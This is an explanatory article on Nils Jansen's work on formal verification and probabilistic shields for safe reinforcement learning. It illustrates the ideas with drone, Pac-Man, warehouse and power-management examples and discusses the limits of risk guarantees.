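# Nils Jansen on shielding and formal guarantees for safe reinforcement learning

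## Why Jansen wants proofs for agents that learn by trial and error

Nils Jansen is a computer scientist who combines machine learning with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a precise specification. He began in formal methods and came to AI later. His doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification* (2015), was about finding bugs in systems that behave partly at random, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He then spent just over a year at the University of Texas at Austin, joined Radboud University in Nijmegen in 2017, and took up the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods at Ruhr University Bochum in November 2023. Since September 2025 he has also held a professorship at Radboud.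 The European Research Council funds his project DEUCE (Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty) with 1.5 million euros, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *ERC Starting Grant 2023*.

DEUCE concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Jansen holds that trial and error does not guarantee safety, either while the agent learns or afterwards. To address this, he computes the danger of the agent's actions in advance from a mathematical model of its surroundings.

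### A delivery drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview that Jansen co-wrote, explains the idea with a drone that delivers packages in a windy city. The city is a grid of cells, some occupied by buildings, and the drone can move north, east, south or west. After each move, the agent that steers the drone observes its new cell and receives a reward, which might be large for a delivery, with a small deduction for every move. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Learning means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

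Q-learning, a classical RL algorithm, shows how little the agent needs to know at the start. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it stores a number $Q(s,a)$, its current estimate of the total reward that will follow. When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

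Here $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. On most steps the agent exploits what it has learned by taking the action with the highest estimate. On a small fixed share of steps it explores, in the simplest version by picking an action at random. The formula has no term for the wind. The drone can learn to fly well in a city that nobody has described to it, but it learns which moves hit a wall by making them and crashing.

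A verifier, by contrast, starts with a description, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a model made of states, actions and the probability of each next state after each action. Suppose the drone must fly north through a street three cells long, too narrow to turn off, and that in each cell the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing it into a building. A safety property states that something bad never happens, here that the drone never hits a building. Model checking automatically computes whether a model satisfies such a property, or the probability that it does. For the street, the calculation works backward from the last cell. With one cell left to fly, the risk of a crash is 0.05. With two left, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975. At the entrance, with three left, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0975, or about 14.3 percent. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this for whole models,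 and where the agent has a choice of actions, they can find the lowest risk that any policy achieves.

### The argument for dividing the work

Jansen's argument starts with the risks of exploration. In an interview for Radboud University's *Using data to make the world safer*, given after he won the grant in the 2022 funding round, he cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as an example of what RL can do. But he warned that a learning agent "can harm itself and its environment, because it tries all possible actions." Two years later, he made the same point in Ruhr University Bochum's announcement *Inaugural lecture Nils Jansen* (2024), saying it is "completely unclear" during learning whether a system could endanger itself or its surroundings.

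AlphaGo is a slightly awkward example, since losing a game of Go hurts nobody. The obvious reply to Jansen is to train drones in a simulator too. This would address the concern about damage during training, provided the simulator resembles the city, but it wouldn't guarantee how the drone will behave after it leaves the simulator. In *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansen (2023) reports that in his group's experiments, agents trained without a safety mechanism still sometimes behaved unsafely after training. Those agents saw only part of their environment's state, which is a harder setting than the drone's grid.

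An agent that maximizes reward weighs the penalty for crashing against its other rewards and penalties, so whether that penalty is large enough to make it avoid crashes depends on every other number in the reward function. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a crash and 0.1 for each move. The narrow street, with its 14.3 percent risk, then carries an expected crash penalty of about 1.4 points, while a detour of 20 extra moves carries a penalty of 2. The agent takes the street and crashes on one flight in seven. Doubling the crash penalty makes the 20-move detour the better choice, but if the detour is 30 moves long, the agent takes the street again.

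Random exploration adds a danger that penalties cannot remove. An agent that explores on a tenth of its steps, with four possible moves, will choose the move into an adjacent wall 2.5 percent of the time, however low a value it has learned for that move. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the penalized agent learned to avoid collisions only after many of them. In another, it settled on the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

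In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) made three further complaints about engineering rewards for safety: it can cause side effects, it can hide bugs, and rewards cannot capture every requirement that can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The third complaint matters most for elaborate requirements. A reward of minus one for a crash and zero for everything else already expresses "crash as rarely as possible", but difficulties start when the same reward also has to account for deliveries.

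Jansen also argues that a model checker can account for rare events and distant consequences before they happen, which learning from experience does badly. After a thousand test flights without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The calculation for the street needed no flights, but it relied on the 5 percent figure, and its result is only as accurate as that figure, as Jansen and his co-authors openly state.

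An agent may still need to learn when a model is available, because computing the best policy outright can be infeasible. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that earns rewards for visiting pick-up and drop-off points. To plan for those rewards, a model must record which points have not yet been visited. Twenty points give more than a million combinations, each multiplied by every possible position of the taxi and the surrounding traffic. The risk of a collision doesn't depend on which points remain, so a model used to calculate that risk can leave them out. The safety problem may therefore be small enough to verify even when the full problem is far too large to solve.

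They use "separation of concerns" to mean that verification handles safety in a small model, while learning optimizes performance in the full environment. Jansen joins the two with a shield, a component that stops an agent from taking actions judged unsafe in the model.

I find this the strongest part of the case because it gives a reason to use both methods. It depends on being able to tell beforehand which features of the world are relevant to safety, which is possible in the taxi task but may not be in others.

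### How much risk is acceptable

Jansen aims to keep the risk of a drone crash acceptable rather than eliminate it. He told the Radboud interviewer that his group precomputes the worst that could happen, then uses the result "to make a decision with an acceptable amount of risk." Könighofer and colleagues explain that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly highly irregularly, so requiring zero risk could leave it with no permitted action.

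In the taxi example, Jansen and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of a collision to 0.5 percent, but they don't say over what period. If the limit applied to each trip, a taxi that ran right at the limit and made 20 trips a day would average one collision every ten days. The figure is surely only an illustration, but it shows that the proof is about whether a risk stays below a given limit in the model. People still have to choose the limit and defend their choice.

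"The worst that could happen" and "an acceptable amount of risk" are also compatible standards once one distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, as most of Jansen's recent work does.

### Chance and ignorance

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023), a position paper Jansen co-wrote, illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a car. If the same force is applied to the car twice, it will not reach exactly the same speed, because of small random effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the world. Probabilities describe it well, and more data will not remove it.

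Now suppose the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. This is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and a better scale would reduce it. Badings and colleagues argue that without information on which masses are more likely, assigning probabilities to them has no logical justification. The cautious course is to find a policy that works for every mass in the range.

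The drone faces both kinds of uncertainty. Chance determines whether a gust hits it in the next cell, and the probability of a gust may not really be 5 percent. If wind records support only a range from 3 to 8 percent, the risk of flying through the street is between 8.7 and 22.1 percent. Jansen's "worst" is then 22.1 percent, and his "acceptable" is a limit to compare it with. More records would narrow both ranges but would not make the gusts less random.

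The line between the two is not always sharp. Gusts that are random to one drone might be partly predictable to another with better sensors, and Badings and colleagues concede that what counts as irreducible "may boil down to a philosophical debate". They also note the Bayesian alternative, which treats ignorance with probabilities too when there is prior knowledge of how likely each possible mass is. This often gives a less conservative answer than planning for the worst.

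Jansen gave a talk titled *Safe Learning Systems* at the Lamarr Institute's AI Colloquium in Dortmund on January 15, 2026. In the abstract, he asks why most autonomous systems haven't adopted RL and answers that "there are significant unsolved challenges". One of the most important, he says, is uncertainty, because such systems operate in surroundings they do not know. As is usual in an abstract, he gives no evidence about why companies make the choices they do, and cost or the quality of existing controllers could also matter.

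In the same abstract, Jansen acknowledges that uncertainty is a problem for his own remedy. RL is attractive because it works in unfamiliar environments, but standard model checking must be given the probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Jansen co-wrote, describes the need for exact probabilities as often prohibitive in practice.

The DEUCE project is an attempt to close this gap. Its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists three obstacles: models of complex environments become too large to verify, real quantities such as position vary continuously while most methods assume separate states, and knowledge of the real world is uncertain. In 2023 Jansen wrote that the state of the art left these challenges "largely unaddressed", and that common case studies in safe RL used idealized settings.

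Besides drones and taxis, Jansen's examples include service robots in a factory, industrial maintenance, and a spacecraft whose planning system advises a human operator on when to change orbit. His chair at Ruhr University Bochum draws its research problems from autonomous systems, industrial projects and planning problems in robotics, according to the university's page. In most of these cases an engineer can define the states and identify the bad ones, but may not know the exact probabilities.

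### The case for penalties and cost limits

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe RL into three approaches: reward shaping, cost constraints and shielding. Reward shaping, which adjusts rewards so that the agent prefers safe actions, has advantages that the criticism above leaves out. It needs no change to the learning algorithm. It also needs no model of the environment, since the Q-learning update uses only what the agent has just experienced. Someone only has to recognize a crash when it happens and assign it a penalty. Könighofer and colleagues also acknowledge that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task, so a shield that prevents this may slow learning. They suggest combining the methods, with penalties for actions that are risky but still permitted.

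Cost constraints fix the main weakness of penalties, which is that someone has to decide how many deliveries a crash is worth. The agent receives a cost signal separate from the reward, and has to maximize reward while keeping expected total cost under a threshold. Badings and colleagues say this approach lets engineers easily specify the behavior they want. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the flight, and nothing else has a cost, then the expected total cost equals the probability of a crash. A constraint can therefore state the same kind of limit that Jansen wants to verify.

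Designers can also make the constraint stricter by applying it to only the worst flights instead of all of them. Suppose a drone crashes on 1 percent of its flights. Among its worst 5 percent of flights, the crash rate is 20 percent, because that group includes every crash. A 10 percent limit on the crash rate would accept the drone's policy if it applied to all flights, but reject it if it applied to the worst 5 percent.

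Neither approach, in its usual form without a model, gives assurance of safety before the first flight. The agent discovers costs only by incurring them, so it may exceed the threshold many times while it learns to respect it. For events that must not happen, Badings and colleagues use shields. If the harm is only a dented drone, learning by trial and error may be acceptable, particularly if a reliable model would cost more to build than the drone.

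Jansen's group has also worked without a ready-made model. On his web page from his Radboud years, Jansen announced Safe SLAC, a method published in 2023 for agents that see the world through camera pixels. Nobody could write out by hand an MDP with a state for every possible image, so the agent learns a compressed model of its environment from the images. It also learns a "safety critic" that estimates how dangerous its actions are.

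## How a probabilistic shield is built and tested

Shields predate their use in machine learning. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed them for hardware too complex to verify. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The controller might respond to the weather, the time of day and the lights at other crossings, and it may be impossible to prove that it always works. Only three rules are critical: the two roads never have a green light together, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield is a small circuit attached to the controller's output, and it can enforce these rules whatever happens inside the controller.

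A circuit that kept both lights red forever would also satisfy the rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore required minimum interference as well as correctness. Their shield changes an output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

### Working backward from disaster

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to learning agents. Its classical shield permits only actions after which the agent can avoid a bad state with certainty. The shield must therefore block actions that would lead to a bad state much later, as well as those that would lead to one immediately. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

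To find those actions, the designers treat the environment as an opponent in a game. They ignore probabilities and consider only what could happen after each action. The calculation starts with the set of bad states and adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The environment can force the agent into a bad state from anywhere in the final set. In every other state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside the set however the environment responds, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

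Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 liters, the tank could gain 6 liters before it could close again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 liters. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 liters. The agent can learn everything else, including how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Computing this shield took less than a second.

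The classical shield is weak because it treats improbable events like likely ones. In the drone example from Könighofer and colleagues, the wind can turn a northward move into a northeastward one. The shield treats the wind as an opponent that does this every time, so it marks cells up to three steps from a building as dangerous. If each gust has a 5 percent probability, three in a row happen about once in 8,000 attempts.

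### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the agent receives a list of safe actions and chooses among them. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. The longer preprint of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses the terms "preemptive" and "post-posed" for these arrangements.

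Post-shielding is easier to add because it works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, though several popular algorithms have versions that do.

Overwriting an action can confuse the agent about what it did. Suppose the drone chooses north, the shield substitutes west, and a reward follows. If the agent credits north, it learns to value a move it never made. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward anyway. With either method, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield must stay on after training.

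In one of their grid experiments, the agent found the best path only when it gave the shield three ranked actions and was not penalized for corrections. The shield took the first safe action in the ranking. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones in tests that included cruise control and an oil pump.

### From certainty to relative risk

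The probabilistic shield can work at either point, but it calculates the risk instead of applying a yes-or-no test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, CONCUR 2020) describes how to build one. (The title of the 2018 preprint has "via" instead of "Using".) The agent in the paper moves around a map that it shares with other moving agents, such as the ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man.

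The designers first learn how the other agents behave by watching each one in small maps and counting its moves. Recording every combination of positions would take too much data, so they note only whether the learning agent is near or far, and in which direction. If a ghost at a junction turned left 30 times out of 40 when Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.75. The designers can then reuse these probabilities in larger mazes.

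Next, they combine the behavior models with a map to form the safety-relevant MDP. Its states record where everyone is and whose turn it is to move. The MDP has no rewards, so it doesn't track which dots Pac-Man has eaten, just as the taxi's collision model leaves out the remaining pick-up points.

A model checker then computes the risk of each action $a$ in each state $s$ over a horizon of $h$ steps:

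$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $m_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from the next state $s'$ in the remaining steps. It equals 1 if $s'$ is a bad state. This is the same backward calculation as for the drone's narrow street, except that the agent can now choose between actions. The calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as it can after this action.

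The last step is to decide which actions to allow. The 2020 shield, known as the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the first. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 0.04 and the first two pass. With δ = 0.1 the limit is 0.20, and all three pass. A higher δ therefore means a stricter shield, and δ = 0 blocks nothing.

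Jansen and colleagues chose a relative test because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. The safest action always passes the relative test, so the agent always has a move. The test is strictest when some action has zero risk, because any δ above 0 then blocks every action that carries risk. But when the lowest available risk is 0.4, δ = 0.5 permits an action with a risk of 0.8. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe δ as hard to tune and point out that the δ-shield does not bound the total risk of a run.

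### Making the calculation feasible

For the classic Pac-Man maze, leaving out the dots reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. That is still far too many to check at once, so Jansen and colleagues split the problem further.

Jansen and his colleagues calculate the risk of each action over only the next ten steps. This saves computation and keeps the comparison between actions meaningful. If a ghost is almost certain to catch Pac-Man eventually, every action has a risk close to 1 over an unlimited horizon, so the shield cannot be used to separate good moves from bad ones. A short horizon also limits the build-up of errors in the learned behavior models.

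Jansen and his coauthors compute the shield separately for each state, so the model checker has to analyze only what can happen within ten steps of that state. They leave out ghosts that are too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time. This produces many models of about a million states each, which several processors can check in parallel.

They also treat each adversary separately and combine the results as independent risks. If one ghost catches Pac-Man with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.28. This shortcut can underestimate the risk because each calculation may assume a different escape. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, he can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so both calculated risks may be near zero even though he is trapped.

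Once computed, the shield is a table of risks. Looking up an action takes almost no time, and the designers can change δ during a run without recomputing the table. They use this for iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ a little to permit more actions, then restores it once progress resumes. If two actions have risks of 0.02 and 0.05, for instance, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.4 unblocks the second. This can free an agent that is stuck in a safe corner, but it allows the agent more risk because it has stalled, even though its surroundings are no safer.

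The number of states is still a practical obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best shielding methods could handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer present software that connects the shield-building program Tempest to standard RL tools. They acknowledge that the software is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

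### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield, with iterative weakening, over 300 training episodes. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The agent used approximate Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from a few features instead of storing a number for every state. The three features were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. With only these features, the agent could learn to react to its immediate situation but not to plan ahead.

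| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one ghost, the shield raised the win rate from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts, it made little difference to the win rate, and with four, neither agent won. The shield still kept Pac-Man alive for longer in the largest maze. To average 340 points without winning, the shielded Pac-Man must have eaten more than 80 dots in a typical game before a ghost caught it.

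Jansen and colleagues attribute the failures to the ten-step horizon. Three or four ghosts can take longer than that to surround Pac-Man. A wrong turn may make capture unavoidable 15 steps before it happens, so the calculation misses the danger. Once capture is within ten steps, every remaining action may be risky, and the shield can only pick the least risky one. Treating the ghosts separately probably made this worse, because when Pac-Man is being surrounded, escaping one ghost can mean moving toward another. A longer horizon would help, but computing the ten-step shield for the largest maze already took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

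In the second experiment, the agent drove a forklift that collected packages in a warehouse and took them to the exit, while other forklifts did the same. Some corridors were too narrow for two forklifts to pass. Without a shield, the agent delivered everything in 16 percent of episodes. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31 percent, shielding four raised it to 59 percent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 percent. Shielding more crossings added little. Most of the danger was near the exit because all the forklifts had to pass through that area, so a shield that covered a small part of the map provided most of the benefit.

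Both experiments show a large advantage for shielding during training, but the comparison favors the shielded agent because it has a model of how its opponents move, while the unshielded agent must learn about them from three or five crude features. Jansen and colleagues conclude that shielded agents need "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" to learn. Their results stop at 300 episodes, so they don't show how long the unshielded agents would have needed to catch up.

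The simplest Pac-Man maze did not need a probabilistic shield either. In an earlier test by Alshiekh and colleagues, with one ghost in a different small maze, an agent with a classical shield won every game from the first episode. The case for accepting risk is stronger when certainty is impossible or impractical, as it is for a drone flying in wind.

### The drone with a fixed risk limit

For their drone demonstrations in *Communications of the ACM* (November 2025), Könighofer and colleagues used a simpler rule than the δ-shield's. The designer sets a risk limit ε, and the shield allows an action if its risk over the horizon is at most ε. With the three risks from before, a limit of 0.03 allows the first two actions. Unlike the δ-shield, this rule does not distinguish between negligible risks, such as 0.0001 and 0.001.

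If the limit is 0.01, none of the three actions passes, and the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's software then allows only the action with the lowest risk. The fallback in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), which Jansen co-wrote, also allows actions whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest. A margin of 0.01 would allow the second action too.

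In the first demonstration, which involved no randomness, the agent had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. A classical shield treated that drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it reached about the same reward as the unshielded agent in much less time.

In the second demonstration, each cell of the grid had its own wind direction and a 5 percent chance that the wind would displace the drone. Könighofer and colleagues used a horizon of 20 steps and compared risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with no shield. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, but the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0.

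The routes may explain this. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the shield blocked the routes that mostly ended in crashes, but the drone still flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than on the unshielded agent's narrow path. With a limit of 0, it had to go all the way around. The detour adds step penalties and requires more correct moves in a row before an exploring agent first reaches the target.

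### When a shield speeds up learning, and when it slows it down

A shield helps most when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task. Pranger and Könighofer placed an agent in a grid with a patrolling opponent. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and its reward stayed low. With a risk limit of 0, the shield handled avoidance and the agent quickly learned to reach its goal. In another grid, where slippery tiles lay beside lava, the unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In both cases, their software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model matched the environment exactly.

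Episodes also last longer when fewer of them end in early crashes. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that crashes after five steps learns almost nothing about the rest of the task. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives this as a reason why shields can speed up learning when rewards are rare.

A shield can also worsen the best result an agent can achieve. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs will still converge with a shield, because a fixed shield and its environment form another MDP. The agent then converges to the best policy the shield permits. For the drone with a limit of 0, that policy was the long way around. The proof requires a fixed shield, so it does not cover iterative weakening.

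In the worst case for learning, a shield blocks exploration altogether. Brorholt and colleagues describe how this can happen when the shield's model is built from the agent's experience. With little data, a cautious shield blocks many actions as too risky. The agent then never collects the data that would show which of those actions are safe, so the shield stays as restrictive as it was at the start.

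## What a probabilistic shield does and does not guarantee

The shield applies its risk limit to one action at a time, and a flight consists of many actions, so a limit of 0.05 does not mean that a drone will crash on at most 5 percent of its flights. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model in which an agent chooses between two actions four times. Action A is always safe, while action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise has the same effect as A. The limit on total risk is 0.1, so the agent may take B once but not twice.

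A shield that computes only future risk allows B every time. On the first move, the risk of B is 0.1, because the calculation assumes that the agent will choose A from then on. As long as the agent survives, the same calculation gives 0.1 again on each later move. An agent that takes B on all four moves has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Over 20 moves, the total would be about 0.88.

When a probabilistic shield permits an action, it guarantees that the agent can still continue in a way that keeps future risk within a set limit. This is useful if a more cautious controller can take over, such as one that lands a drone. But the guarantee does not limit total risk, so it provides little assurance about an agent that stays in control and keeps taking risks.

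Jansen and colleagues warned in 2020 that "a sequence of bad choices" could violate safety with high probability. The abstract of the same paper says that the shield lets an agent "adhere to safety constraints with high probability", but in general, whether the agent does so also depends on which permitted actions it chooses.

### Three ways to treat past risk

Könighofer and colleagues ask whether the shield should allow B on the second move, and consider three answers. The shield could ignore past risk and allow B. It could count past risk and allow B only if the agent chose A on the first move. Or it could forbid B outright.

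Forbidding B works in this model, but in other models the same caution can block every action even though a safe policy exists. Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter shield in 2020 that has this problem, because its calculation assumes that the agent will act as dangerously as possible after the current action. In the four-move model, this shield would block even A on the first move, because taking B on the three remaining moves carries a risk of 27 percent. The agent would have no permitted action, although choosing A every time carries no risk.

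A permissive policy limits total risk, including past risk. It lists the allowed actions for each state, and every way of following the list keeps total risk within the limit. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), Junges, Jansen and colleagues computed such lists before learning began. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a grid where a janitor moves about at random. The designers know the probabilities of the janitor's moves, but the robot has to learn the penalty for each floor surface by driving on it.

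Some actions are safe separately but not together. In a small model with a risk limit of 0.3, the agent chooses between *a* and *b* in one state and between *c* and *d* in another. Only *a* and *c* together exceed the limit, with a risk of 0.36. A list of allowed actions must leave out either *a* or *c*, although each belongs to some safe policy. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the model. In the chain they use for the proof, 20 decisions produce 184,756 minimal conflicts. They therefore compute one list at a time. The agent learns the best policy on that list, the designers exclude this policy and compute another list, and they repeat this until the result is good enough or provably optimal.

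Könighofer and colleagues ignore past risk, the choice closest to the classical shield, which permits any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification. They also object that permissive policies are conservative, hard to compute, and block actions because of earlier risks "even when those risks were successfully averted". In 2020, Jansen and colleagues similarly argued that finding a permissive policy takes more computation than model checking, and that designers would need several such policies because no single one is the most permissive.

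An agent deciding what to do next can reasonably ignore the risks it has already survived, because after surviving B it is in the same position as if it had chosen A. But a limit on total risk applies across many runs. If 1,000 drones take B on all four moves, about 344 crash, while the limit allows 100. An operator who has promised to respect that limit can't ignore the risks that some drones survived, because other drones took the same risks and crashed.

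### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The δ-shield, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest one, avoids the problem in the four-move model. Action A has no risk, so any δ above 0 blocks B. It can fail where some risk is unavoidable, as Heck and colleagues showed in May 2026. (Sebastian Junges, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on the δ-shield, is one of the authors. Jansen is not.)

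In one model from Heck and colleagues, the agent makes three moves. The last carries a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent does, and the agent can take an extra risk of 0.1 on each of the first two. If the limit is 0.2, taking one extra risk is acceptable because the total is 0.19, but taking both brings it to 0.271. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits both, because each on its own raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double. They also prove that for any δ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the δ-shield permits an action that already makes it impossible to stay within the limit.

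Heck and colleagues then ask whether any other shield could do better. They define a shield as a rule that takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out, without information about what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. A safe shield keeps total risk within the limit whatever policy the agent follows. A fully permissive shield never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield has both.

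The proof needs only five states. In the drone example, suppose the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5 and a gust carries the drone into either the left or the right street with equal probability. In each street, it can land safely or fly on and certainly crash. Flying on only in the left street, or only in the right, leads to a crash on half of all flights, which the limit allows. Flying on in both streets always leads to a crash.

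Suppose the drone is in the left street and the agent proposes to fly on. A fully permissive shield must allow this, because the agent may be following the policy that takes the risk only on the left. For the same reason, it must allow flying on in the right street. Together, these permissions also allow the policy that always crashes. Keeping better records would not help, because each flight enters only one street, so the shield cannot learn what the agent would have done in the other. Adding a random step at the start extends the proof to other limits.

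This problem is harder than the conflict between *a* and *c*, where a record of the agent's first choice would be enough to decide whether to allow the second. It can also arise when a crash isn't certain. A real drone could face it if the limit allowed a risky shortcut in one of two kinds of weather, but not in both.

### Shields that give up part of one property

Heck and colleagues designed several shields that keep one of the two properties and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield is fully permissive. It keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added, and assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every path it did not take. For an agent that does not randomize, the shield permits the next action if

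$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - m(s_k)\bigr] \;\le\; \varepsilon - m(s_0)$$

Here $m(s)$ is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state $s$, so the bracket is the risk that action $a_k$ adds. $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$, given the agent's choices, and ε is the limit on total risk. In the four-move model, the first B adds 0.1, which reaches the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1, so the shield blocks it. In the two-street model, flying on adds 0.5 in whichever street the drone enters. The shield permits it in both streets, and the total risk is 1.

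The pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the most dangerous behavior on every path not taken. It permits risk only after the agent has made enough safe choices. In the three-move model with a limit of 0.2, it blocks the extra risk on the first move, because the worst possible total risk is 0.271. Once the agent has made the first move without that risk, the worst possible total is 0.19 and the shield permits everything. In the two-street model, it never lets the drone fly on. In the experiments, it permitted almost exactly the same actions as a classical shield.

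The third design is also safe, but learns which risks the agent tries to take. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds the agent's other choices one at a time, each time recomputing the highest total risk that any permitted policy could produce. If the total exceeds the limit, it rejects the addition. In the two-street model, it might accept flying on in the left street and then reject it in the right. If the design accepts a useless risk early, it may therefore have to reject a useful one later.

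Designers can build this shield offline from a log of earlier runs, or online while the agent operates. The online version blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode onward. Updating during an episode would be faster, but Heck and colleagues show that it would be unsafe. If two flights started with the same shield, one into the left street and one into the right, the shield would permit the risk in each street because that risk fits within the safety limit on its own. The drone could then fly on in either street.

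### What happened in the experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task, in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The greedy agent maximized reward and ignored safety. The table gives its total risk and, in parentheses, the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
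|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.010 (79%) |
| Power management, 0.2 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Larger drone grid, 0.01 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) |
| Larger drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

The additive δ-shield tests the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk, rather than their ratio. In the power-management task, it blocked almost no actions and left the agent's risk at 0.479. Each action probably added too little risk to fail the test, but the total over many actions was large. With a limit of 0.01, the optimistic shield reduced the risk only to 0.165, while the online shield reduced it to 0.010.

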